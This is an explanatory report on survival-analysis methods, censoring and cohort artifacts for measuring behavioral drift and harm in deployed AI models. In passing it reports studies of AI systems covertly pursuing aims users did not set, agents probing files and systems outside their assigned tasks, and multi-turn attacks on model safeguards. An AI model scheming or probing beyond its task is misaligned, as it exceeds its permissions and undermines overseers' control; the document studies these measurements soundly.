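# Right-censoring and cohort artifacts in measuring behavioral drift of deployed AI models

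## What a trend in deployment records can and cannot show

Behavioral drift is a change over time in what an AI model does when it receives the same input in the same context. Companies look for it in telemetry (the usage, safety and enforcement records that a deployed system produces), and outsiders look for it in published incident counts. Both can rise or fall for reasons outside the model. One reason is right-censoring, which occurs when observation of an account or conversation stops before the event of interest, so an analyst knows only that the event had not happened by then. Another is cohort artifacts, which arise because accounts created at different times differ in who opened them and how long they have been observed. These differences can be mistaken for a change in the model.

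Suppose a company runs an automated classifier over its chatbot's conversations, and the number flagged as harmful rises from 120 to 170 per 100,000 over a few months. A chart of this rate can't show whether it rose because the model changed, because its users or their requests changed, or because the recording changed, for instance when engineers installed a more sensitive classifier.

Deployed models sometimes change without an announcement. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model) over more than four months. The checks tracked the probabilities a model assigns to its next word or word fragment, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

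Recording practices also change, sometimes by much more. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which takes reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States, received 67,000 reports marked "Generative AI" in all of 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that 380,000 of the later reports came from Amazon, which had scanned its AI training data for matches to already known images. Amazon says none of those reports concerned AI-generated material. Without them, there were 105,000 reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in the previous twelve, so there may still have been a rise, but a far smaller one than the headlines described.

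Researchers often cannot tell what caused a trend in deployment records. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. It classified them by "disempowerment potential", meaning their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The prevalence of such conversations rose, most sharply around June 2025, close to the release of two new Claude models, but the paper does not attribute the rise to any single cause. High-risk topics such as relationships had become more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics cannot fully explain the rise. The rise also took several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to disclose their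 troubles, or different people may have been leaving ratings. If better models drew fewer complaints about plain mistakes, troubling conversations would make up a larger share of the remaining ratings even if they occurred no more often.

### Drift and burden

Burden is the total amount of a harmful behavior occurring in use, whatever its cause. Anyone staffing a crisis team or deciding whether to restrict a product needs to know the burden, while anyone deciding whether to roll back a model needs to know whether it has drifted. New users with riskier requests raise the burden without any drift, and a model can get worse while its burden falls because people have stopped using it.

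Writers on monitoring do not always distinguish the two. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) groups silent updates by a provider, changes in what users send and the decline in quality with longer prompts as "model drift". That is enough for an operator who only wants an alarm, but a trend analysis has to separate these causes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses "drift" in a sense closer to the one used here, to mean a change in a model's disposition, which is its stable tendency to behave in particular ways. Such a change can occur, for instance, after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

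The older vocabulary of machine learning only partly fits behavioral drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers models that predict diagnoses and risks. It tests separately for covariate shift, in which the patients change, and concept drift, in which the relation between patients' features and their true outcomes changes. Concept drift can occur even when a model's parameters are frozen, because it comes from changes in medicine.

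Deployment records can also reflect safeguards outside the model. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports rates of unsafe output for the model alone and expects lower rates in the live product, where other safeguards intervene. A new filter can therefore reduce the unsafe output that reaches users without changing the model's behavior.

Drift and burden can move in opposite directions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm US users had with chatbots, and in how many the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The total rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the number of harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The burden therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7, while the share of conversations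 that were harmful fell from 60% to 33% as newer default models replaced older ones.

The levels deserve little trust because Mengesha and colleagues took their failure shares from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports tests on deliberately difficult conversations and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. They also applied ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. When they simulated the uncertainty in their inputs, exposure rose while harm per conversation fell in 59% of the runs, both rose in 10%, and the rest were too close to call.

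### The accounting identity

One equation covers all the ways in which a recorded rate can move:

**recorded rate = Σ over user groups (share of use × behavior rate × probability of detection × share reported so far) + false positives**

The behavior rate is how often the model shows the harmful behavior in a group's conversations. Detection means that a classifier, a reviewer or a user notices it. The share reported so far is the fraction of noticed events that have reached the database. False positives are harmless conversations recorded as harmful.

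Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for infections. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those see a doctor, and doctors report 55% of the cases they see. About 30% of infections are therefore reported, so 1,000 reported cases represent roughly 3,400 infections. If publicity leads more people to see a doctor, reports rise even if the number of infections stays the same.

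The chatbot chart works the same way. Let ordinary users account for 95% of conversations, with 100 harmful events per 100,000, and a high-risk group for 5%, with 2,100 per 100,000. The true rate is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 2,100 = 200. The classifier catches half of these events, every catch reaches the database at once, and 20 false positives bring the recorded rate to 120. Three different changes then lift it to 170, with the number of conversations held constant:

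| | High-risk share of use | True events per 100,000 | Share detected | Recorded per 100,000 | Drift | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 5% | 200 | 50% | 120 | | |
| Model changed | 5% | 300 | 50% | 170 | yes | up by half |
| Users changed | 10% | 300 | 50% | 170 | none | up by half |
| Recording changed | 5% | 200 | 75% | 170 | none | unchanged |

Known sources of error each act on particular terms:

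- **Share of use.** A composition shift, meaning a change in the mix of users, tasks or products, acts here, and standardization (recomputing the rate with the mix held fixed) corrects for it. Departures and bans alter the mix as well. So do records that begin late and never include the users who left early.
- **Behavior rate.** Drift acts here, but so does anything that changes requests within a group. Right-censoring makes the estimate too low when analysts count recently opened accounts as if they had finished their histories.
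- **Probability of detection and false positives.** New classifiers, thresholds, definitions and reporting habits move both.
- **Share reported so far.** Delay makes the latest months look better than they were, and a nowcast estimates the events still missing.

The behavior rate within a group of requests measures a property of the model only if the group is narrow enough that its requests stay alike. As Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a model's behavior always depends on the context that elicits it. So the rise that Sharma and colleagues found within topics could still come from a change in users, if the people asking about relationships in late 2025 were in more serious trouble than those who asked a year earlier.

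A comparison series can sometimes serve as a proxy for a factor that was not measured. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) counts public reports of AI systems covertly pursuing aims that their users did not set. These reports rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month of the five-month study to 319 in the last, while general discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold. If the chance that someone posts about an incident rose in proportion to discussion, adjusting for it leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold, which still combines the effects of growth in use, new kinds of users and any change in the models.

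### Hazard, survival and the risk set

A monthly rate omits how long each account has been observed. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, uses that information. In the following example of six invented accounts, the event is an account's first flagged conversation, and the records end in calendar week 10.

| Account | Signed up (week) | Last observed (week) | Weeks observed | Why observation ended |
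|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | first flag |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | records end |
| C | 1 | 4 | 3 | moved to a service without logging |
| D | 2 | 7 | 5 | first flag |
| E | 4 | 10 | 6 | records end |
| F | 6 | 10 | 4 | records end |

The risk set at a given moment consists of the accounts under observation that could still have the event. It includes all six accounts two weeks after signup, but only B, D and E at five weeks. The hazard is the chance that an account in the risk set will have the event in the next short interval. It is 1 in 6 at week two, 1 in 3 at week five, and zero in the other weeks.

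The survival function, S(t), is the probability of having had no event by time t. With time in whole weeks and h(t) for the hazard,

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

At week five this gives 5/6 × 2/3, or 56%. Cumulative incidence is the share of the starting group that has had the event by then, here 1 − 0.56 = 44%. The subtraction is valid only if no competing event, such as a ban, prevents a first flag. Dividing the two flagged accounts by six would give 33%, which is too low because C and F left observation before week five. The multiplication is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which assumes that accounts that leave observation resemble those that remain.

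Medicine faced these problems first, because patients enter studies on different dates, move away, and die of causes other than the one under study. *Mathematical epidemiology* calls John Graunt's 1662 analysis of London's weekly death records the first approach to a theory of competing risks. In 1837, a notice headed *Medical Statistics* described William Farr's method for finding how dangerous a disease is at different points in its course. This measure is close to a hazard measured from the start of illness.

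### Clocks

The table of accounts records signup and last observation as calendar dates, but the hazard is a function of tenure, the time since an account was created. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) converts dates to elapsed time in the same way for 825 women diagnosed with ovarian cancer during the 1990s, measuring each woman's time from her own diagnosis. The risk of death was highest in the first year after diagnosis. A chart by calendar year would have mixed newly diagnosed women with long-term survivors.

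OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. If users move toward longer conversations, more conversations will go wrong, even though the model responds to any given history as it did before. Researchers have begun to apply survival methods to conversations, with time counted in turns. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) defines the event as a model's first wrong answer under adversarial questioning and treats a conversation with no errors after eight turns as right-censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same approach to agents, which are models that act over many steps, and censors at step 20.

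The last time scale is the age of the model version. People who try a new version in its first week may differ from those who arrive months later, and ways to get around its refusals can spread over time. An unannounced update resets the version's age without changing the model's name, so an outside analyst may measure it from the wrong date.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

If each of a model's replies has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation of ten replies has a 1.0% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. The chance is 2.0% for a conversation of twenty replies and 26% for an account that receives 300. Heavier use alone therefore raises the share of conversations and accounts with a harmful reply, while the rate per reply stays flat.

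Published figures differ in the same way depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicide, they were 0.15% and 0.05%, but these two are not directly comparable because the user figure covers only explicit indicators, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

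Reports to NCMEC are another unit of count. One report can cover several images, and the same image or user can appear in several reports, so reports and pieces of content do not correspond one-to-one even when their totals are close. For the first half of 2025, OpenAI counted 75,027 reports and 74,559 pieces of reported content.

Time is also part of the unit. Victorian hospital death rates of around 90 per 100 were deaths per 100 patient-years, and several patients occupied each bed over a year. Critics at the time scoffed at the figures, which they misread as nine patients in ten dying. Vandenbroucke points out that 90 deaths per 100 patient-years is the same incidence as 1.73 per 100 patient-weeks. A rate per unit of time can exceed 100%, unlike a risk, which is the share of a group that has the event.

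For measuring drift, the most useful unit is usually a single reply with its preceding context, since that is what an analyst can hold fixed. Measuring burden, meaning the number of people affected, requires counting accounts or, better, persons, since one person may hold several accounts.

### A model that never changes

A simple test of whether a method of analysis produces false drift is to apply it to a model whose parameters, settings and filters stay fixed. The probability of each response to a given input in a given context is then the same every day, although individual replies vary. Any apparent drift beyond that random variation must come from the users, the period of observation or the recording. The rows "Users changed" and "Recording changed" in the chatbot table are examples, although the rise in burden in "Users changed" is real.

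Kaplan uses a laboratory version called a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should find no difference. A method that always returned zero would pass this test, so Kaplan also measured how small a real change the method could detect, by fine-tuning models on medical advice and raising the share of harmful advice from 0% to 100%.

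## Accounts and conversations not yet followed to the end

Suppose a chatbot's model, users and classifier never change, nobody leaves, and every account that hasn't been flagged has a 2% chance each week of having its first flagged conversation. After t weeks, the expected share of accounts with at least one flag is 1 − 0.98^t. An analyst groups the accounts into signup cohorts (accounts created in the same period) and calculates this share for each cohort on the day the records end. The last row of the table shows a variant in which the weekly chance has actually doubled.

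| Weeks since signup | Weekly hazard | Ever flagged | Average weeks to first flag, flagged accounts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 2% | 65% | 22.0 |
| 26 | 2% | 41% | 12.4 |
| 13 | 2% | 23% | 6.7 |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 13 | 4% | 41% | 6.4 |

The share of accounts with a flag falls from 65% in the oldest cohort to 8% in the newest only because the newer accounts have had fewer weeks to get one, not because safety improved. This is the simplest form of right-censoring, in which the records end on the same date for every account and nothing else cuts observation short.

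The same arithmetic can hide a real change. If the hazard doubles for the 13-week cohort, 41% of its accounts get a flag, the same share as in the 26-week cohort.

Comparing cohorts at equal tenure removes both errors. Thirteen weeks after signup, every cohort with the 2% hazard had reached 23%, while the cohort with the 4% hazard had reached 41%. But a comparison with the newest cohort can use only the first four weeks of each cohort's history.

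A single figure for the whole service has the same problem whenever growth speeds up or slows down. If signups have long grown at a steady rate g per week, the share of all accounts that have ever had a flag settles at 0.02 / (0.02 + g). This share is 50% when signups grow by 2% a week and 29% when they grow by 5%. Faster growth makes the service look safer because the average account is younger.

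Epidemiologists face this problem early in an outbreak, when many patients have neither died nor recovered and the ratio of deaths to cases is too low. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* corrects the ratio by estimating what fraction of the eventual deaths should already have happened, using the dates patients fell ill and the usual delay from illness to death. For Hong Kong's 2003 SARS epidemic, it assumes an exponential delay with a mean of 35.9 days. With that delay, 24% of the eventual deaths happen within ten days of falling ill, so a ratio calculated at that point would be about a quarter of the final one.

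### Why averaging over observed events fails

An analyst might instead average the time to first flag over the accounts that have one. In the table this average falls from 22 weeks to 2.5, which makes the model seem to be getting worse fast, although the share flagged among the same accounts seemed to show an improvement. The true average is 1/0.02, or 50 weeks, in every cohort with the 2% hazard, but the newest cohort cannot show an average above four weeks, whatever its hazard. The real change, a doubling of the hazard in the 13-week cohort, lowers that cohort's average only from 6.7 weeks to 6.4.

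The tutorial *Survival and time-to-event* demonstrates the error on a US health survey of 56,253 participants, 8,366 of whom died during follow-up. It trains a model to predict time to death using only data from those who died. On other people who died, the model's average error of 45 months looks passable, but for 58.5% of the survivors it predicts death before the date they were last known to be alive. The training data excluded most of the people likely to live longest because they were still alive when follow-up ended.

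Published statistics on AI and software security contain the same mistake. The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon attackers exploit newly disclosed software flaws, calculates times only for flaws with a known exploit. Tom's Hardware reported from the site's "survival curve" that none of the current year's flaws remain unexploited after six weeks, compared with about 24% of the previous year's. Yet KnowBe4's *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock*, citing the same website, reports that attackers exploit under 1% of all flaws. The curve therefore omits more than 99% of flaws, and for the current year it also omits every flaw that attackers will exploit but haven't yet.

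An unfinished year can turn the average time from disclosure to exploit negative if some flaws were exploited before they were disclosed. StackHawk (2026), a security company, acknowledges that an unfinished year makes recent times look short, but wrongly argues that the bias "can only pull a number toward zero" and so cannot explain a negative average. Suppose two flaws are exploited ten days before disclosure and a third 50 days after. The average is +10 days, but if the records end before the third exploit, it is −10. Attackers may well have become faster, but these averages cannot show by how much.

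*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) is a more careful example from real use. It followed each of 648,959 lines of code that people and AI coding agents had added to 215 open-source projects, until someone modified it or until December 31, 2025. Most lines were still unmodified at the end, after a median of 218 days. The modified lines had lasted a median of 40 days, and quoting only that number would make code seem short-lived.

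### Kaplan–Meier on eight accounts

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958, uses data from each account for as long as it has been observed. In this invented example, the records end in calendar week 12 and nobody leaves before then.

| Account | Signed up (week) | Weeks from signup to end of records | First flag (weeks after signup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | none |
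| 3 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | none |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | none |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | none |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | none |

The calculation is the same as for the six accounts earlier, with one step for each week of tenure in which a first flag occurs.

| Weeks after signup | Risk set | First flags | Hazard | Share still unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1/7 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 86% × 4/5 = 69% |
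| 8 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 69% × 2/3 = 46% |

An estimated 54% of accounts get a flag within twelve weeks. Dividing the three flagged accounts by all eight would give 38%, which is too low because it treats account 8 as safe for twelve weeks based on only two weeks of data. Leaving out the unflagged accounts that are younger than twelve weeks would give three out of four, or 75%, which is too high because it counts young accounts only if they have a flag. Using only accounts 1 and 2, which have been open for the full twelve weeks, is fair, but the resulting 50% is based on just two accounts.

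Eight accounts are still far too few for a precise estimate. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate the estimator's uncertainty, gives a standard error of 22 percentage points here. Much of that comes from the last step, where one of the three remaining accounts is flagged and the curve drops by a third. The right-hand end of a Kaplan–Meier curve depends on the few units with the longest follow-up, and in telemetry those are the earliest adopters.

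Handling censored records is simple but easy to get wrong. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents on medical data, describes a submission by the coding agent Codex that added 100,000 to the follow-up times of censored cancer patients. This kept those patients in the risk set to the end, as if doctors had watched them survive. It is another form of the 38% error. The faulty component had about 37% of the weight in the agent's final prediction.

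### Cumulative hazards, rates and restricted means

The Nelson–Aalen estimator adds up the hazards instead of multiplying the shares that survive them:

H(t) = sum of (events ÷ risk set) over all event times up to t.

For the eight accounts, the cumulative hazard is H(12) = 1/7 + 1/5 + 1/3 = 0.68. It is not a probability, so it can exceed 1. It is useful because its slope is the hazard. A constant hazard of 2% a week plots as a straight line that rises by 0.02 each week, and a cohort whose hazard has doubled plots as a line twice as steep from the first week on. With large risk sets, e^(−H(t)) is almost equal to the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For these eight accounts, e^(−H(12)) is 51% and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 46%.

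An even simpler summary is the number of events divided by the total time at risk. The eight accounts had three first flags in a total of 49 weeks, counting each account until its first flag or the end of the records, so the rate is 3/49, or 6.1 per 100 account-weeks. This rate also gives the correct comparison between cohorts in the opening example. Per 1,000 accounts, the 52-week cohort has about 650 first flags in 32,500 account-weeks and the 4-week cohort has 78 in 3,900, so both rates are 2.0 per 100. The cohort with the doubled hazard has 412 in 10,300, or 4.0 per 100.

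Dividing first flags by account-weeks allows cohorts of different ages to be compared when the hazard does not depend on tenure. Suppose, however, that every account has a weekly hazard of 5% during its first four weeks and 1% afterwards. A 4-week cohort then has 5.0 first flags per 100 account-weeks, while a 52-week cohort has 1.4. The new accounts look three and a half times as dangerous, even though both cohorts have the same hazard at each tenure. Calculating the rate separately for each band of tenure avoids this.

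Restricted mean survival time answers the question that the average over flagged accounts got wrong. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the average survival up to a chosen time point, and estimate it as the area under the survival curve up to that point. For the eight accounts over twelve weeks, the area is

(3 × 1) + (2 × 0.86) + (3 × 0.69) + (4 × 0.46) = 8.6 weeks (using unrounded shares).

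The average account therefore goes 8.6 of its first 12 weeks without a flag. When the hazard of the 13-week cohort doubles, its restricted mean over 13 weeks falls from 11.5 to 10.3 weeks. The calculation can include accounts younger than the horizon, because the Kaplan–Meier curve already allows for them. But the horizon must not exceed the longest observed follow-up, as *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* points out, or the analyst has to extrapolate the curve.

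Royston and Parmar recommend the measure for cases in which a hazard ratio, meaning one group's hazard divided by another's, changes over time. The ratio did change in the study of AI-written code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, reports that the hazard of modification for agents' code was 0.83 times that for human code over the whole period, but 1.01 times in the first 14 days. The restricted means over 90 days differed by 0.8 days, which was not statistically significant. A study that stopped after two weeks would have found almost no difference in hazard. The published studies that the paper reviews use windows from three days to about a year.

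### The independent-censoring assumption

Like Kaplan–Meier, the other estimators assume that censored accounts have the same future risk as those that remain, given the characteristics the analysis adjusts for. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* calls this independent censoring. The assumption fails, for instance, when users leave because of what happened in their conversations.

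When observation ends only because the records end, the assumption holds within any group of accounts created in the same week, since they all have the same tenure at that point. It can still fail when an analyst pools cohorts. For example, an analyst might combine 1,000 accounts that have been open for 52 weeks and have a 2% hazard with 1,000 that have been open for 13 weeks and have a 4% hazard. The pooled hazard is about 3% until week 13 and 2% afterwards, because only the older cohort is left. Users appear to become safer after three months, although no account's hazard changes. Separate curves for each cohort would show two constant hazards.

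*Auto-MD-bench* found a severe version of this error in the work of another AI research agent, which used the same kind of US health survey data as the tutorial. The survey recruits people in two-year cycles, and the cycle completely determines how long each person could have been followed. The agent gave extra weight to people who remained under observation so that they would represent those who did not, but it ignored the cycle when calculating the weights. Its predicted survival for some cycles fell to between 10% and 30%.

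In the code study, the results also depended on when the code was merged. Over the whole period, code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, had a hazard of modification 0.95 times that of human code, which is no clear difference. Among contributions merged on or after May 16, 2025, the ratio was 0.61. The follow-up paper notes that when the end date is fixed, only earlier contributions can be observed for a longer window. Lengthening the window therefore changes both which code is studied and for how long, so the results for two windows can differ even if the hazard never depends on the code's age.

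### Events that happen more than once

Most misuse is not a one-time event, and an analysis of first flags discards everything after the first. The mean cumulative function, M(t), is the average number of events per account by tenure t:

M(t) = sum of (events ÷ accounts under observation) over all event times up to t.

The formula resembles Nelson–Aalen, but an account stays in the denominator after an event because it can have another. Suppose that account 1 also had flags in weeks 6 and 9 after signup. The number of accounts under observation is 7 in week 3, 6 in weeks 5 and 6, and 4 in weeks 8 and 9, so

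M(12) = 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.98.

The average account therefore has about one flag in its first twelve weeks. Dividing the five flags by the eight accounts would give 0.63, which is too low for the same reason as before.

An experiment in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of analysis can differ. Jiang and Colditz gave 200 AI agents, built on nine models, the same 18 tasks and recorded "probing", such as opening files outside the task's folder or searching the system. Every agent finished all 18 tasks, so nothing was censored. Agents probed in 641 of the 3,600 tasks, so the mean cumulative function reached 3.2 probed tasks per agent by the end. It rose almost linearly because agents probed in 17% to 19% of tasks throughout.

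Only 72 of the agents, or 36%, ever probed, and they did so in about half of their tasks. If every agent had had the same 18% chance of probing on each task, about 97% would have probed at least once. An analysis of first events would use only 72 of the 641 probed tasks. Its hazard would tend to fall from task to task as the agents prone to probing left the risk set, even though the overall rate of probing did not decline.

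### Survival studies of language models

Researchers have applied these methods to language models mainly in experiments, where they choose the length of each conversation in advance. If every conversation runs to turn eight unless a failure ends it sooner, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that fails by turn eight equals the observed proportion. Censoring at turn eight then limits only what researchers can learn about later turns. In live use, the length of follow-up varies with the signup date, and users decide when to stop.

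*Time-To-Inconsistency* put 700 questions to nine models and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. It then challenged the model up to eight times, for example by claiming that most people disagreed. The data cover 36,951 turns. In the test set, 88 of 140 conversations contained a wrong answer within eight rounds. The paper fitted several survival models and used each to sort conversations into risk groups. The high-risk group's hazard was 1.87 to 2.67 times the low-risk group's, depending on the survival model. The median time to the first wrong answer was 4.1 to 4.6 rounds in the high-risk group. For the low-risk group, the paper could give only a lower bound on the median, close to the eight-round limit.

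The paper measures how far the user's prompts move from one subject to another, and reports that a large total movement over the conversation protects against errors. This finding may be an artifact of follow-up, because the total can only grow as a conversation continues, so conversations that go longer without an error accumulate more movement. The paper argues that a second type of model, which describes how quickly failure arrives, confirms the effect, but that model uses summaries of whole conversations and is therefore especially vulnerable to this problem. A fair test would compare totals at the same turn, using only conversations that had reached that turn without an error.

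*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. In 84,540 runs with eight model families, an agent could claim the small reward at any of 20 steps, and claiming it counted as failure. About 17% of the runs failed, many of them at the first step. To compare conditions, the study used a discrete-time hazard model, which is a logistic regression with one row for each step that each agent reached:

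log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + βX.

Here α(t) lets the underlying hazard differ at every step, and X contains the experimental conditions and the model family. Telling the agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of claiming at a given step by 8.65 compared with an adult persona. Letting agents see what others did had almost no effect (odds ratio 0.99). The same regression would work for weekly account data, where each row would be one account in one week.

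The study reports a restricted mean of 16.47 steps and a median time of 17 steps among the runs that failed. The median cannot describe a typical run, because more than 80% of runs never failed. The two figures are also hard to reconcile, because the restricted mean would have been above 17 if half of the failures had come at step 17 or later.

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models to resist attacks spread over several turns. An automatic judge scored each reply from −3 to 3 for safety, and the first score below 2 counted as failure. The estimated probability of reaching turn ten without a failure was 4% for the original model and 71% after training. The gap depends on the definition of failure. When any score below 3 counted, the estimates were 2% and 42%.

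This study comes closest to live data because its test conversations followed scripts of different lengths, averaging 6.3 turns with a maximum of ten. More than half had six turns or fewer, so the estimate for turn ten assumes the shorter conversations would have continued like the longer ones. The model's behavior did not affect the length of a script, which removes one source of bias. But if the longer scripts contained harder attacks, the later part of the curve would be too pessimistic for conversations in general.

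## Users who leave, are banned or stop a conversation

In most of the examples so far, observation ended because the records did, but it can also end because of something in the account's history. A user whose requests keep meeting refusals may quit, and companies ban accounts they catch misusing a product. If the accounts that leave differ in risk from those that remain, the censoring is informative, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is then wrong no matter how many accounts there are.

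The direction of the error depends on who leaves. Suppose 900 accounts each have a 0.5% weekly chance of misuse and 100 accounts have a 10% chance, an average of 1.45%. If the company bans half of the risky accounts, the average among the rest falls to 1.0%, although no user and no model has changed. If harmless users lose interest first, the average rises. Similarly, *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes patients who move to another hospital because their treatment is not working. These patients are the most likely to stop the drug, but the first hospital's data don't include when they stop, so patients seem to stay on the drug longer than they do.

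Users of AI agents can also cut a single run short. In Claude Code, a coding agent, a turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing context or corrections, and 7% because they had enough help to continue alone. A user who has enough help ends a turn that was going well, but a correction may come just before an error, in which case treating the turn as ordinary censoring makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

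### Censoring or competing event

A user's departure is censoring if the event being studied could still happen unobserved, and a competing event if it makes that event impossible. The same departure can be either, depending on what the study measures. A ban is a competing event in a study of how many accounts will misuse a service, because a banned account can no longer be used. If the study instead measures how many people will misuse any chatbot, the ban is censoring, because the person may keep using chatbots where the study can't observe them.

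*Informative Censoring* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much an estimate can depend on how people who leave are handled. The study followed 441 COVID-19 patients in five New York hospitals and at first treated those discharged alive as censored. This gave a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 43.1% for 30-day mortality, when the true figure was 24.0%. A search of death records found only one further death after final discharge. The estimate was too high because Kaplan–Meier assumes that censored patients die at the same rate as those still in hospital, and these patients had been well enough to go home.

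Treating discharge as censoring also distorted comparisons between age groups. It put the hazard of death for patients over 65 at 3.2 times that for patients under 45, whereas treating discharge as a competing event gave a ratio of 5.9. Younger patients had gone home sooner, so the young patients still in the risk set were unusually sick.

### A constant misuse hazard with changing exits

Suppose an account that has neither misused the service nor left has a constant misuse hazard of 1% a week and an exit hazard of 3% a week. Only the first misuse counts. With constant hazards a for misuse and b for exit, the cumulative incidence of misuse by week t is

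F(t) = a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t)).

An analyst who treats exits as censoring and takes one minus Kaplan–Meier gets 1 − e^(−at), in which b does not appear.

| Weekly misuse hazard | Weekly exit hazard | True cumulative incidence, 52 weeks | One minus Kaplan–Meier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 22% | 41% |
| 1% | 1% | 32% | 41% |
| 2% | 7% | 22% | 65% |

If exits fall to 1% a week, perhaps because the product has become more useful, the share of accounts that misuse it rises from 22% to 32% even though the misuse hazard has not changed. In the last row the misuse hazard has doubled, but users leave so quickly that the share is still 22%.

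The 22% is the share of new accounts that a safety team should expect to misuse the service within a year, so it is the figure to use for planning staff and reviews. The 41% is the share that would misuse it if nobody could leave. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes this as the probability in an ideal world without the other events. It is correct only if the accounts that left would have kept the same 1% hazard, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that no data can test this, because nobody observes what those accounts would have done had they stayed. The 1% hazard is the most useful of the three for detecting drift, though it still depends on which users remain.

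The same distinction applies when a company compares two versions of a product. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) separates a total effect, which includes any effect that works through the competing event, from a direct effect, which does not. If a version irritated people enough that they quit, its total effect would be to reduce misuse, even if it had no direct effect on anyone who stayed. The paper also warns that a ratio of hazards is not generally a causal effect. Even in a randomized test, the accounts that survive one version may differ from those that survive the other.

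### Aalen–Johansen and Fine–Gray

With real records, the starting point is the cause-specific hazard of misuse:

h₁(t) = first misuse events in week t ÷ accounts still active and free of misuse.

The Aalen–Johansen estimator turns this into a cumulative incidence:

F(t) = sum of S(u − 1) × h₁(u) over all weeks u up to t.

Here S(u − 1) is the share of accounts that had neither misused the service nor left by the end of the previous week. In the example with 3% exits, the first week adds 1% of all accounts, the second adds 1% of the remaining 96%, and so on. One minus Kaplan–Meier would add 1% of 99% in the second week, as if everyone who left were still there. The estimator still removes accounts whose records merely end from the risk set and assumes that their censoring is independent.

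The table shows that the Aalen–Johansen estimate can change without any drift. It also shows that a ratio of cause-specific hazards can differ from a ratio of probabilities, since the hazard doubles between the first and last rows while the probability stays the same.

The Fine–Gray model, published in 1999, is a regression for the cumulative incidence itself. It keeps accounts that have left in the risk set, although they can no longer misuse anything. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, concede that this has puzzled many people, and explain it with a "reduction factor" r(t), the share of that enlarged risk set that is still active:

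λ(t) = r(t) × h₁(t), where r(t) = S(t) / (1 − F(t)).

The regression compares the rate λ(t), known as the subdistribution hazard, between groups. At week 52, r is 0.16 with 3% exits and 0.52 with 1% exits. The subdistribution hazard is therefore 0.16% a week in one cohort and 0.52% in the other, although the misuse hazard is 1% in both. An analyst who interpreted this difference as a change in behavior would wrongly conclude that misuse had risen sharply. *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2026) found that, in simulated heart-disease trials, the Fine–Gray and cause-specific results differed more as the competing event became more common.

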